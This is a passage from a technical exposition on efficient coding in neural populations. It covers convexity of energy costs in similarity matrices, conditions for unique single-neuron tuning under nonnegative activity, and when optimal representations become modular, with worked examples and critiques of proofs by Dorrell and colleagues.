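Unequal averages work the same way, with other factors in place of √½. In the one-target example, populations with |a|² of 1/4 and 1 have weight costs of 4 and 1, which average 2.5. The pooled population has |a|² = 5/8 and a weight cost of 1.6. Dorrell and colleagues prove the general case differently, by writing the smallest weight cost as the trace of YᵀYQ⁺ and applying a known result about pseudo-inverses.

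Several other costs and requirements keep the problem convex, so one can combine them freely:

| Cost or requirement | In terms of Q |
|---|---|
| Mean squared activity | Sum of the diagonal entries, divided by N |
| Each neuron's total activity, squared and added up over neurons | Sum of all entries, if activity is nonnegative |
| Squared input weights of a linear network | A weighted sum of the entries |
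| Squared readout weights | A convex function |
| Nonnegative activity | Q is completely positive |
| Hidden units are ReLUs | A convex set, by the pooling argument |

A matrix is completely positive if it contains the dot products of some set of nonnegative vectors. Such a matrix has no negative entries and no negative eigenvalues, but with five or more inputs, some matrices with both properties are not completely positive. A cap on each neuron's firing rate also gives a convex set, but the cap has no effect if the number of neurons is unlimited, because we can replace any neuron with four copies that fire at half its rate and leave Q unchanged.

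Dorrell and colleagues took the change of variables from Sengupta, Pehlevan and colleagues (2018), in *Manifold-tiling Localized Receptive Fields are Optimal in Similarity-preserving Neural Networks*. The objective in that paper had no targets or readout, and rewarded nonnegative populations for responding similarly to similar inputs. When the inputs vary smoothly along a symmetric shape, such as a ring, each neuron in the optimal population responds to a small stretch of it. Place cells in the rodent hippocampus similarly each fire in a small part of a room. For the ring, *Neuroscience-inspired online unsupervised learning algorithms* (2019) gives the optimal tuning curves as cosines cut off at zero. Dorrell and colleagues extended the method from this one objective to a family of problems, including ones with decodable targets and penalties on weights. A follow-up on sparse autoencoders,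 *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), also traces the convexity to 2008 work on dictionary learning by Bach and colleagues.

### Convexity does not guarantee a unique optimum

Because the problem is convex, every locally optimal Q is globally optimal. A search usually adjusts the activities rather than Q, but a local optimum is still global if the population includes enough silent neurons. If another population would use less energy, we can shrink the current activities very slightly and give the silent neurons a scaled-down copy of that population's activities. By convexity, even this small step reduces the energy used.

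None of this means that only one Q is optimal. A convex function can have a flat bottom, like a trough. Take a linear network with nonnegative activity that pays for its weights but not for its activity, and let both layers add constants for free. We can then raise a neuron's firing rate by 10 for every input and subtract the effect at the output. The cost stays the same and Q changes, so infinitely many similarity matrices are optimal. (They all agree once we subtract each neuron's mean.)

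Uniqueness follows if the cost is strictly convex, meaning that its value at the midpoint between any two different matrices is lower than the average of its values at those matrices. The function 4|a|² + 1/|a|² is strictly convex in |a|², but the weight cost alone is not always strictly convex. Dorrell and colleagues discuss uniqueness at several points in their appendices, with arguments of varying strength.

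Their strongest result is for a nonnegative affine autoencoder, a network that reproduces its inputs through a hidden layer of nonnegative units and whose objective penalizes activity and both sets of weights. The hidden activity is a linear map F of the inputs plus a constant vector, and every direction in which the inputs vary is also a target. Within those directions, the readout penalty is the trace of (FᵀF)⁻¹, which is strictly convex in FᵀF. All optimal networks therefore share the same FᵀF, and so the same similarity matrix once each neuron's mean is subtracted. Their constant vectors must also have the same length, because otherwise their activity penalties would differ.

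The appendix also claims that the loss is strictly convex for networks that may reconstruct their targets imperfectly, with a squared error and a penalty on readout weights. The proof relies on a certain second derivative always being positive, but this derivative is zero for some changes in Q. For example, adding a neuron whose activity is uncorrelated with the targets and with all the other neurons would change Q, but the best readout would ignore the new neuron, so the loss would stay the same. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* claims only convexity for the same kind of loss. An activity cost would penalise the useless neuron, so the full problem may still have a unique solution, but a proof would have to use that cost.

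Dorrell and colleagues start from a problem with nonnegative activity and exactly decodable targets. They prove that this problem is convex, but they don't prove in general that Q is unique. Their theorem on single-neuron tuning needs a unique Q, so it assumes strict convexity. If activity can be negative, the square-root formula proves uniqueness directly.

### Neuron numbers and computing time

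Pooling two populations adds their neurons together, so the argument can fail when the number of neurons is limited. For example, a single neuron can respond to the light alone or to the tone alone, but the average of the two similarity matrices describes two responses at right angles, which require at least two neurons.

Dorrell and colleagues assume at least as many neurons as data points. This is enough if responses can be negative, because N responses span at most N dimensions. Nonnegative responses can need more neurons. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* uses N(N + 1)/2 as a safe upper limit on the number needed, which is 5,050 for 100 images.

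Few recordings contain that many neurons, but a smaller population can have the same best solution. Removing neurons can never lower the minimum cost, so if the best solution with unlimited neurons needs only a few, it is also the best for any smaller population with at least that many. In the one-target example, a single neuron with a = 0.71 reaches the minimum cost of 4 however many trials there are. A minimum representation-norm solution needs only r neurons, one per independent target.

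When the optimum does need many neurons, Dorrell and colleagues suggest replacing the limit on the number of neurons with a limit on the sum of Q's singular values, which would keep the problem convex. But for a similarity matrix that sum is the total squared activity, so the new limit would be another limit on activity and might not produce a population of the right size.

The reformulated problem is convex, but fast algorithms for convex problems must repeatedly check whether a proposed solution is allowed. Here that means checking whether a matrix is completely positive, which is NP-hard. One can approximate the set of completely positive matrices by larger, simpler sets, or adjust the activities directly and then try to prove that the result is optimal. At present, the reformulation is more useful for proving theorems than for computing the best population.

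### Do brains and trained networks minimise these costs?

Many artificial networks are explicitly trained to minimise at least one such cost. Weight decay penalises squared weights, which in a two-layer linear network is the minimum weight-norm cost. The dependence of the minimum weight-norm solution on the inputs agrees with what Ziyin and Chuang found for weight decay in deeper linear networks.

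Training can have a similar effect without any penalty. When gradient descent takes very small steps in a two-layer linear network, WᵀW and FFᵀ change by equal amounts, so their difference stays constant. If all weights start near zero, the two matrices remain nearly equal, and equality characterises the minimum weight-norm solution. This may help explain why the MNIST network, which also started from small weights, developed a task-like geometry by itself. If the weights start large, their initial imbalance persists. Braun and colleagues therefore describe the preference for economical solutions as "an inductive bias rather than a general principle". Nobody has derived a comparable formula for deep nonlinear networks.

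For brains, the case for penalizing weights as well as firing rests partly on energy. Dorrell and colleagues cite evidence that synaptic transmission uses more energy than any other part of spiking, but they chose squared penalties for mathematical convenience. The energy a brain uses for signalling may depend more directly on the number of spikes and how many synapses each one passes through. A different penalty can select a different similarity matrix, as happens with the two minimum-norm solutions.

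Braun and colleagues suggest robustness as another reason, since synapses fluctuate in strength. In linear networks, the need for robustness leads to the same geometry as a penalty on activity and readout weights. If we found that geometry in a brain area, we therefore could not tell whether it evolved to save energy or to tolerate unreliable synapses.

Finding localised responses in a brain area might not show that the area has optimised anything. Sengupta and colleagues proved that neurons with localised responses are optimal under their objective. But Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025) argue in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* that such responses can also arise as a by-product of learning, without an explicit efficient-coding objective. They point out that the early layers of deep networks develop localised responses in this way and that early sensory areas of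 the brain might too.

Another difficulty is that the predicted geometry depends on all the targets a population serves, and an experimenter may know only some of them. If the number of signals were the only target, the population would use the least energy by responding identically to the light and the tone. If another brain area also had to distinguish the light from the tone, the responses would have to differ. An experimenter who knew only about the count would then conclude that the population was wasting energy.

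## Nonnegative activity and the uniqueness of single-neuron tuning

If energy penalties have determined the similarity matrix Q, only a rotation or reflection O of the population remains free. Firing rates can't be negative, so O must keep every entry of OZ nonnegative. If only permutations do this, single-neuron tuning is unique.

Recovering Z from Q in this way is an established problem in matrix theory. In *Non-Negative matrix factorization revisited*, Huang, Sidiropoulos and Swami treat it as the symmetric case of nonnegative matrix factorisation, which splits a matrix into two nonnegative factors.

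### Three datasets with two neurons

For two neurons, we can plot the response to each input as a point, with neuron 1's activity on the horizontal axis and neuron 2's on the vertical axis. A rotation turns all the points together around the origin, but they must all stay in the upper right quadrant because activity is nonnegative.

In the first dataset, two inputs evoke the responses (2, 1) and (1, 2). These points lie about 27 and 63 degrees above the horizontal axis, so we can turn them together by up to 27 degrees in either direction without making any response negative. Turning them clockwise as far as possible gives (2.24, 0) and (1.79, 1.34). Q is unchanged, with 5 on the diagonal and 4 off it. But neuron 2, which used to respond to both inputs, now responds only to the second.

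The second dataset is the four corners of the unit square, (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). This is the original light-and-tone recording with every rate divided by five. The responses to the light alone and the tone alone are at right angles, and the quadrant is 90 degrees wide, so one must lie on each axis. They can only stay where they are or swap places.

The third dataset is the second without (0, 0). Rotations don't move the origin, so removing this point makes no new rotation possible, and again only the swap is allowed.

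*On the number of CP factorizations of a completely positive matrix* (Shaked-Monderer, 2020) gives an exact rule for two neurons with different tuning. The tuning is unique if Q contains a zero for some pair of inputs that both evoke activity, and otherwise infinitely many rotations are possible. Since activity is nonnegative, such a zero means that one of the inputs activates only neuron 1 and the other only neuron 2. The rule also covers larger populations if we count neurons with proportional responses as one. We can always replace a neuron with two copies that each fire at 0.71 times its rate, but when the rule is met, extra neurons add no other freedom.

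### The scattering theorem

For larger populations, Dorrell and colleagues prove that tuning is unique if the responses are spread widely enough to enclose an ellipse (with three or more neurons, an ellipsoid). Let z̄ be the vector of the neurons' mean activities. Choose any positive definite matrix G whose diagonal entries are the squared means, Gⱼⱼ = z̄ⱼ², and define

E = {z̄ + x : xᵀG⁻¹x = 1}

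The off-diagonal entries of G are free, so there is a whole family of ellipses. All of them have their centre at the mean response, and along each neuron's axis they extend from zero to twice that neuron's mean. The theorem requires at least one of them to meet two conditions:

- **Enclosure:** conv{z₁, …, z_N} ⊇ E. The convex hull of the responses, which is the set of all their weighted averages, contains the ellipse.
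- **Contact:** conv{z₁, …, z_N}\* ∩ bd(E\*) = {λeₖ : λ ≥ 0}. The star denotes the weight vectors whose weighted sum is nonnegative everywhere on a set, bd denotes a boundary, and eₖ is the vector that picks out neuron k. In words, if a weighted sum of the neurons is nonnegative for all the data and the whole ellipse, and is zero somewhere on the ellipse, then it is a multiple of a single neuron.

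If both hold, every rotation or reflection that keeps the responses nonnegative is a permutation.

In the proof, each row o of O defines a new neuron as a weighted sum of the old ones. This sum must be nonnegative for every response, so by enclosure it is also nonnegative on the ellipse. Its lowest value there is o·z̄ − √(oᵀGo), so

(o·z̄)² ≥ oᵀGo

Summed over all the rows, the left sides of these inequalities equal |z̄|² because O preserves lengths. The right sides add up to the sum of G's diagonal entries, which is also |z̄|². Each inequality must therefore be an equality, so every new neuron reaches zero somewhere on the ellipse. By the contact condition, each new neuron is then a multiple of one old neuron, and since the rows of O have length 1, it is an exact copy.

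For the unit square, the mean response is (1/2, 1/2), so both diagonal entries of G are 1/4. If the off-diagonal entries are zero, E is a circle of radius 1/2 about the centre of the square, and it touches each side at its midpoint. The square contains the circle, so enclosure holds. In the contact condition, the weights must be nonnegative because the data include (1, 0) and (0, 1). The minimum of the weighted sum on the circle is (o₁ + o₂ − |o|)/2, which is zero only when one of the weights is zero. Both conditions hold, and the theorem correctly allows only the swap.

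### Two pairs of place cells

Dorrell and colleagues illustrate the theorem with pairs of neurons tuned like place cells to position along a line. A pair with well-separated fields met the conditions. When they moved the fields closer together, the pair no longer met the conditions, and they found a rotation that produced different tuning curves with the same dot products.

Here are two simpler pairs on a track with seven positions:

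| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separated pair, neuron 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Separated pair, neuron 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Overlapping pair, neuron 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Overlapping pair, neuron 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Overlapping pair after rotation, neuron 1 | 0 | 1.39 | 3.61 | 3.33 | 1.39 | 0 | 0 |
| Overlapping pair after rotation, neuron 2 | 0 | 0.28 | 0 | 1.39 | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |

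The convex hull of the separated pair's responses is a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). Both neurons have a mean activity of 0.57, and a circle of that radius about the mean response just fits inside the triangle, so this pair passes. In the overlapping pair, neither neuron fires alone, so the hull meets the axes only at the origin, and no permitted ellipse fits inside it. We can rotate these responses by up to 34 degrees, after which neuron 2 has two place fields instead of one.

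Two neurons' place fields can overlap somewhat without making a rotation possible. The separated neurons both fire at position 4, but each also has positions where it fires alone. If place fields have tails that never reach zero, some rotation is always possible, although it may be tiny.

### A counterexample to the converse

Dorrell and colleagues conjecture that their condition might also be necessary, so that every population that fails it could be rotated. The third dataset is a counterexample. Its mean response is (2/3, 2/3), so every permitted ellipse reaches 4/3 along both axes, while no neuron's activity exceeds 1. The ellipse therefore extends beyond the data whatever the off-diagonal entries of G, yet no rotation except the swap is possible. The statement in the main text and the full statement in the appendix both require the convex hull itself to contain the ellipse, so the counterexample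 applies to both.

However, enclosure depends on facts that don't affect which rotations are possible, such as whether the experiment includes a trial without any signal and how often each input occurs. If we repeat the trial with both signals in the second dataset, the means rise to 0.6 and the ellipses reach 1.2, so the unit square fails the theorem's condition too. Any neuron whose mean is more than half its peak fails this condition.

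The proof suggests a repair, because it uses enclosure only to show that a weighted sum that is nonnegative on the data is also nonnegative on the ellipse. This requires only that every point of the ellipse be a sum of responses with nonnegative weights, which don't have to add up to 1. The set of all such sums is the cone of the data. In the third dataset, the cone is the entire quadrant, which contains every permitted ellipse.

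When the cone replaces the hull, the condition is necessary and sufficient for two neurons and agrees with Shaked-Monderer's rule. For three neurons, it is sufficient but not necessary, because it still depends on how often each input occurs. *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) notes that, for the related problem of splitting a matrix into two different nonnegative factors, a necessary and sufficient condition is known only for two-column factors.

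### Why nonnegativity without spread is not enough

*How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* states that nonnegativity breaks rotational symmetry. Nonnegativity rules out many rotations, but not necessarily all of them. If every neuron responds at least a little to every input, a small enough rotation of the population keeps all activity nonnegative. Arbitrarily small rotations can make activity negative only if some neuron is silent for some input, because that neuron can't fire any less.

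A population of m neurons can rotate in m(m − 1)/2 independent directions, one for each pair of neurons. In *Uniqueness of nonnegative matrix factorizations by rigidity theory*, Krone and Kubjas (2019) prove that blocking all infinitesimal rotations takes at least m(m − 1)/2 + 1 zeros in the table of activities, which is 2 zeros for two neurons and 4,951 for a hundred.

Uniqueness also depends on where the zeros are. Shaked-Monderer shows that the tuning can be unique only if, for any two neurons, some input activates the first but not the second and another does the opposite. If neuron 1 fires whenever neuron 2 does, no two of their joint responses are at right angles, so we can rotate these two neurons and leave the others alone. So if even one neuron has some background activity for every input, every other neuron's tuning is ambiguous, because we can rotate that neuron together with any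 of them.

Even when every pair meets this requirement, the tuning may not be unique. Consider three neurons and a set of inputs that evoke all the rearrangements of one response:

| Rearrangements of | Number of zeros | Other three-neuron populations with the same Q, apart from reordering |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 3 | Infinitely many |
| (2, 1, 0) | 6 | One |
| (3, 1, 0) | 6 | None |

For (1, 1, 0), three inputs each silence a different neuron, which gives one zero too few to fix the tuning. We can rotate the responses by any angle around the line on which all three neurons are equally active without making any activity negative. Half a turn takes (0, 1, 1) to (4/3, 1/3, 1/3), so the input that used to silence neuron 1 now drives it most strongly.

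For (2, 1, 0), a 180° rotation replaces every activity z with 2 − z, which flips each neuron's tuning curve upside down. Small rotations are impossible here, so this population passes Krone and Kubjas's test, which checks only nearby solutions. For (3, 1, 0), a 180° rotation would make some activities −1/3, and only permutations remain, even though no input activates only one neuron.

An older scattering condition, which goes back to Donoho and Stodden's *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* (2004), explains this pattern. They showed that a factorisation is unique if some of the data are suitably spread across the faces of the nonnegative region, where at least one entry is zero. The later version requires the cone of the data to contain every x whose entries add up to at least √(m − 1)|x|. These points form a round cone that touches every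 face. With two neurons (m = 2), this cone fills the quadrant, so there must be a response on each axis. With three (m = 3), it is narrower, and the rearrangements of (3, 1, 0) enclose it, but those of (1, 1, 0) lie on its surface and don't.

The rearrangements of (2, 1, 0) also enclose the cone, but only barely, because they touch it at points away from the faces. *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (2024) therefore also requires that no rotation or reflection other than a permutation keeps the data nonnegative. This is the property we want to establish, but the requirement is mild, since data that enclose the cone typically meet it. For more than two neurons, *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) shows that the two requirements together amount to enclosing the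 part of a slightly wider cone that lies within the nonnegative region.

The theorem of Dorrell and colleagues isn't looser than this condition in every case, although they introduce it as a much looser version. The third dataset meets the older condition but fails the theorem. So do the six rearrangements of (3, 1, 0), which all lie in one plane and so can't enclose an ellipsoid. If one of these inputs occurs a thousand times as often as each of the others, even the version with the cone fails, because the mean response lies so close to an edge of the cone that no ellipsoid centred there can reach zero for every neuron without leaving the cone. Yet repeating an input makes no new rotation possible, so the tuning is as unique as before. Dorrell and colleagues also note that checking a scattering condition is often NP-hard.

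### Raising activity by a constant

If the readout is affine, a population can also rotate its responses and keep them nonnegative by adding a constant to its firing rates, which the readout then subtracts. For instance, turning the unit square clockwise by 45 degrees moves the light's response to (0.71, −0.71). Adding 0.71 to neuron 2's activity makes all activities nonnegative again, but raises the mean squared activity from 1 to 1.5.

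Dorrell and colleagues use this cost to prove a weaker uniqueness result for groups of neurons. Suppose the costs determine Q once we subtract each neuron's mean, and two groups of neurons can reach their extreme values together in every combination. An optimal population then never mixes the groups, even if the neurons within each group can still rotate among themselves. Mixed neurons would need constants large enough to offset both groups' minima at once, so the squares of their constants would add up to more than those of separate neurons.

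### One variable in one channel or two

Nonnegativity can also determine how many kinds of neuron a population contains. In the retina, ON neurons fire more as a stimulus value rises, and OFF neurons fire more as it falls. Splitting a variable between the two kinds can save energy, because each neuron covers only part of the range. Not all variables are split this way, and Sterling and Laughlin conjectured in 2015 that whether a variable is split depends on its sparsity, meaning how often it is at its resting value.

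Dorrell and colleagues tested this with a single variable I, which an affine readout must recover from nonnegative activity. The cost is again the mean squared activity plus λ times the squared readout weights. They show that each neuron in the optimal population belongs to one of two types. ON neurons fire in proportion to I − θ when I is above a threshold θ, and OFF neurons fire in proportion to θ − I when I is below it. With the best firing rates for a given threshold, the cost is

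2√λ (√⟨[I − θ]₊²⟩ + √⟨[θ − I]₊²⟩)

where angle brackets denote an average over inputs and [ ]₊ replaces negative values with zero.

Let the lowest value of I be 0. With θ = 0 there is only an ON channel, and the bracket equals √⟨I²⟩. Raising θ slightly adds an OFF neuron that fires only when I = 0, which adds θ√P(I = 0) to the bracket. At the same time, the ON neuron fires less, which saves about θ⟨I⟩/√⟨I²⟩. The ON channel alone is therefore better if

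P(I = 0) > ⟨I⟩²/⟨I²⟩

Because the problem is convex in Q, this comparison with nearby solutions also settles the global question.

For the light that was off in three of five trials, dim (2) in one and bright (4) in one, ⟨I⟩ is 1.2 and ⟨I²⟩ is 4, so the rule's threshold is 0.36. The light is off with probability 0.6, which is above the threshold, so a single ON channel is best. If the light is instead off, dim and bright equally often, the threshold is 0.6 and the probability that the light is off is only 0.33. The best population then has an ON neuron that fires only for the bright light and an OFF neuron that fires only when the light is off. Neither fires for the dim light. For λ = 1, the loss is 4.62 for this pair and 5.16 for an ON neuron alone. Each neuron in the pair sometimes fires alone, so their tuning is unique.

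As Dorrell and colleagues gradually made I = 0 more common in simulations, the range of the ON neurons widened and the range of the OFF neurons narrowed, until the OFF neurons disappeared at the predicted threshold. The researchers conclude that sparsity can explain why the retina, whose codes are dense, splits variables into ON and OFF channels while sparse cortical codes do not.

The rule assumes that a lone ON neuron is more efficient than a lone OFF neuron. When I can only be 0 or 1, ⟨I⟩ and ⟨I²⟩ both equal P(I = 1), so the rule favours a lone ON neuron when P(I = 0) is above one half. Below one half, a lone OFF neuron is more efficient than the pair the rule would select, because the rule's assumption no longer holds.

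To see why, let u and v be the lengths of the population's responses to 1 and 0. The best responses are at right angles, and the cost is

P(I = 1)u² + P(I = 0)v² + λ/(u² + v²)

The readout cost depends only on the sum u² + v², so the total cost is lowest when all the activity is in the response to the rarer value. When P(I = 0) is one half, a lone ON neuron, a lone OFF neuron and every mixture of the two are equally good. Infinitely many similarity matrices are then optimal, although Dorrell and colleagues write that convexity guarantees a unique solution to this problem.

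## When each neuron encodes one underlying variable

Energy costs and nonnegative activity can leave a population with only one possible set of tuning curves, but those curves need not follow the sources one by one. Suppose a light and a tone each vary around a usual level, and only one of them departs from it at a time:

| | Light up | Light down | Tone up | Tone down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 | 0 |
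| Neuron 2 | 1.41 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |

The four responses are again the corners of a square, so the tuning is unique, but both neurons respond to both the light and the tone. Neurons are modular, meaning that each depends on one source, only under further conditions on how the sources vary.

### Independent sources

Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, proved that neurons become modular when their firing is nonnegative and uses as little energy as possible, provided that the sources are independent and the neurons respond linearly. Every source has mean zero, variance σ² and a range from −a to a. Neuron j's firing rate is a weighted sum of the sources plus a constant, where Mⱼₖ is its weight on source k. Neurons that never fired would use the least energy, so the theorem fixes the neurons' total variance at a value C.

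As in the result on groups of neurons, the constants decide the outcome. Independent sources can all take their worst values for a neuron at once, so its constant must be a times the sum of its absolute weights. Its mean squared activity is its variance plus the square of the constant, and over the whole population this adds up to

(1 + a²/σ²)C + a² Σⱼ Σₖ≠ₗ |Mⱼₖ||Mⱼₗ|

The first term is the same for every allowed population. The second is zero only if no neuron has weights on two sources, so every population that minimizes the total is modular. Such a population may still contain several neurons for the same source, since four copies at half the activity give the same total as one neuron.

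In a second theorem, the network receives mixtures of the sources and must reconstruct them through a linear readout whose squared weights have a fixed sum. This requirement replaces the fixed variance. If the sources enter the mixture along perpendicular directions and with equal strength, the optimal linear code is again modular, even though the network never receives the sources separately.

The published version of this second theorem did not assume that neurons respond linearly, and Jacob Zavatone-Veth found that the proof failed without that assumption. In a corrected version, Whittington and colleagues add the assumption and give a counterexample to the original theorem. It has two independent sources, each uniform between −1 and 1. Two neurons have firing rates equal to the positive and negative parts of (s₁ + s₂)/√2, and two more have rates equal to those of (s₁ − s₂)/√2. All four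 neurons are mixed, but their rates need no added constant, and their total mean squared activity is 2/3, compared with 4/3 for the best linear code with the same readout cost.

Splitting s₁ and s₂ themselves into ON and OFF neurons also uses an energy of 2/3, as does splitting any other rotated pair. In this example, modular and mixed neurons therefore use the same energy once they can respond nonlinearly.

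For nonlinear networks, the evidence is experimental. Whittington and colleagues first trained shallow networks on mixtures of six independent sources. The hidden units became modular only when they combined nonnegativity with penalties on activity and weights, and removing any one of the three produced mixed units. Replacing all three with a sparsity penalty did not make the units modular. They then trained ReLU networks with five hidden layers on cubed inputs, so that the networks had to undo a nonlinearity. The early layers stayed mixed while the later ones became modular, which fits the theory because only the later layers can be linear in the sources.

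Mutually exclusive categories are not independent, so they need a separate argument. For a given amount of activity, the readout weights are smallest when the responses to different categories are at right angles. Two nonnegative responses are at right angles only if no neuron is active in both. Therefore, under conditions similar to those of the second theorem, each neuron in the best population responds to at most one category.

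### Range instead of independence

Modularity does not require the sources to be fully independent. In *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) consider any finite dataset of sources. The population's activity must be a linear function of the sources plus a constant, and an affine readout must recover the sources exactly. Subject to these constraints, the representation minimizes mean squared activity plus λ times the squared input and readout weights.

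They compare one mixed neuron with the two modular neurons that could replace it. Subtract each source's mean first, and let mⱼ be the distance from the mean of source j to its minimum. (If the maximum is closer to the mean, we reverse the source's sign, because a neuron can encode darkness as easily as brightness.) The mixed neuron fires at w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + b, where b is just large enough to prevent negative activity. The modular neurons keep the weights w₁ and w₂ but need constants of only |w₁|m₁ and |w₂|m₂. The variances cancel in the comparison, so replacing the mixed neuron saves

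b² + 2w₁w₂⟨s₁s₂⟩ − (w₁m₁)² − (w₂m₂)²

where angle brackets denote an average over the data. If the saving is negative, the mixed neuron is cheaper. For any number of sources, the best population is modular if and only if

(minᵢ w·sᵢ)² + Σⱼ≠ₖ wⱼwₖ⟨sⱼsₖ⟩ > Σⱼ (wⱼmⱼ)²

for every list of weights w that involves at least two sources.

The penalty on weights doesn't appear in this condition. For each source, we can collect the population's weights into a vector. For vectors of given lengths, the readout penalty is smallest when they are at right angles, as they always are in a modular population, so the penalty never favours mixing. Conversely, if some w violates the inequality, we can shift a little activity from the modular neurons to a new neuron with weights proportional to w. The energy saved grows in proportion to the amount shifted, while the readout penalty grows only with its square, so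 a small enough shift always lowers the total loss, whatever the value of λ.

The condition also has a geometric form. Let G be the matrix with mⱼ² on its diagonal and −⟨sⱼsₖ⟩ elsewhere, and let E be the ellipse of points x with xᵀG⁻¹x = 1. The population is modular if the convex hull of the source values contains E. This ellipse lies in the space of source values, and the data determine it completely. The similar ellipse in the theorem on unique tuning surrounds the mean response of the neurons, and the off-diagonal entries of its matrix are free.

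We can compare two datasets, the corners and the diamond. In the corners, the light and the tone are each one unit above or below their usual level, in all four combinations (±1, ±1). In the diamond, only one of them changes at a time, as in the opening example, which gives (±1, 0) and (0, ±1). The four points in each dataset are equally common.

| Dataset | Activity of the two neurons | Mean squared activity |
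|---|---|---|
| Corners | s₁ + 1 and s₂ + 1 | 4 |
| Corners | 0.71(s₁ ± s₂) + 1.41 | 6 |
| Diamond | s₁ + 1 and s₂ + 1 | 3 |
| Diamond | 0.71(s₁ ± s₂) + 0.71 | 2 |

The weight costs are the same in all four rows. The light and the tone are uncorrelated in both datasets, and each has a minimum of −1, so E is a circle of radius 1 in both. The square spanned by the corners contains this circle, but the diamond lies inside the circle. The inequality gives the same answer. For the corners, it is (|w₁| + |w₂|)² > w₁² + w₂², which is true whenever both weights are nonzero. For the diamond, the left side is only the larger of w₁² and w₂², so every mixture violates the inequality.

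The diamond is the square formed by the corners, rotated by 45 degrees and shrunk. The sum and difference of its two sources, the light and the tone, are independent, and each of the more efficient neurons encodes one of them. These neurons are mixed with respect to the light and the tone but modular with respect to their sum and difference. The theorem takes the list of sources as given, so whether a population counts as modular depends on that list.

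Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues call two sources range independent if they can reach their extremes in every combination. Range independence is sufficient for modular neurons, however strongly the sources are correlated. It remains sufficient if the activity penalty uses another exponent greater than 1 instead of 2, and for sources with several dimensions, such as an angle on a circle.

The ellipse test is reliable only when G has no negative eigenvalues. Otherwise, one has to check the inequality itself. Suppose a light and a tone each occur in 10% of trials and occur together in 6%. All four combinations are possible, so the best population is modular. But the correlation is so large relative to the distances mⱼ that E becomes a hyperbola, which no convex hull can contain. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues write that the population must mix in such cases, but in this example the inequality is satisfied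 for every w. The difference between the two tests could matter in practice, because many natural variables are rarely active and tend to occur together.

Uncorrelated sources can also lack corners, as two oscillations do when one is twice as fast as the other. Whenever cos t reaches its minimum of −1, cos 2t reaches its maximum of 1. A neuron firing at cos t + 0.2 cos 2t plus a constant needs a constant of only 0.8, whose square is 0.64. Separate neurons need constants of 1 and 0.2, whose squares add up to 1.04. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues proved that linear recurrent networks with a strong enough penalty on their recurrent weights should mix two frequencies if one is a whole multiple of the other. If the ratio is irrational, the oscillations eventually come close to every combination of values, and the network should keep them in separate neurons. Trained linear and ReLU networks matched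 both predictions. For other ratios, such as 3 to 2, the researchers proved modularity only in special cases but found it in simulations.

### Cutting corners in trained networks

In simulations of the linear problem, removing a single critical data point turned a modular population into a mixed one. Across many datasets, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues found that the size of the violation of the inequalities predicted how strongly the most mixed neuron combined the sources, while a standard measure of statistical dependence between the sources did not.

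They then asked whether nonlinear networks behave similarly. In one task, a network with 25 hidden ReLU units saw an image of 81 pixels, divided into nine regions, with one pixel switched on. It had to report which region contained the pixel and where in that region the pixel was, each as a number from one to nine. With penalties on activity and weights, and with all 81 combinations present, each hidden unit encoded one of the two numbers. The researchers changed the training set in three ways:

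- Removing combinations from one corner of the nine-by-nine grid produced mixed units, although removing only the corner point itself did not.
- Removing combinations along the diagonals, from the centre outwards, left the units modular, even when the removal finally reached the corner points.
- Duplicating combinations on the diagonal, which correlates the two numbers but leaves every combination in place, caused much less mixing than corner removal that made the numbers equally dependent.

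The same ordering appeared in a nonlinear autoencoder with three sources and in an image autoencoder trained on rendered scenes with six sources. The image autoencoder restricted each latent unit to ten possible values instead of requiring nonnegative activity, so the effect of missing corners is not specific to firing rates. These experiments confirm the direction of the theory's predictions, but none locates the boundary between modular and mixed representations as exactly as the linear theorem does.

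The theorem also gives rare combinations implausibly large influence, because it requires the network to reproduce every data point exactly. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues simulated the corners dataset with one corner reduced to 1% of trials. The population stayed modular when errors were penalized heavily, but with a lighter penalty the network reconstructed the rare corner poorly and encoded the data with mixed neurons, as if that corner were absent.

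### Sources that overlap in the inputs

So far, each source has affected the inputs along a direction at right angles to the others. In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell and colleagues drop this restriction. The input is x = Ks, where column j of the mixing matrix K describes how source j affects the sensors. The columns need only be linearly independent. The population must reconstruct x, subject to the same penalty as before.

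If two columns of K point in similar directions, the weight penalty favours encoding their sources in similar directions too, so it is no longer neutral about mixing. The new ellipse takes this into account:

G = λD(KᵀK)D − λ(KᵀK)⁻¹ − Σ

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the sources, and D is a diagonal matrix with

Dⱼⱼ² = (Σⱼⱼ + mⱼ² + λ[(KᵀK)⁻¹]ⱼⱼ) / (λ[KᵀK]ⱼⱼ)

The inverse of Dⱼⱼ is the sum of the squared weights on source j in the best modular population. The formula comes from adding a small amount of a mixed neuron to that population and checking whether the total loss falls. Because the problem is convex in the similarity matrix, a modular population that no small addition can improve is the best of all populations.

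Theorem 1 of *Convex Efficient Coding* states that the optimal population encodes every source, with at most one source per neuron, if and only if the convex hull of the sources contains the new ellipse and any points where the two touch lie in the directions of single sources. The second condition excludes ties between modular and mixed populations. When the columns of K are at right angles, G reduces to the earlier matrix, so the proviso about negative eigenvalues also applies here.

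Overlap can change the outcome in either direction. Let λ = 1 and the columns of K have length 1. Take the corners dataset again, and add a hexagon of equally common points: the four points of the diamond plus (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

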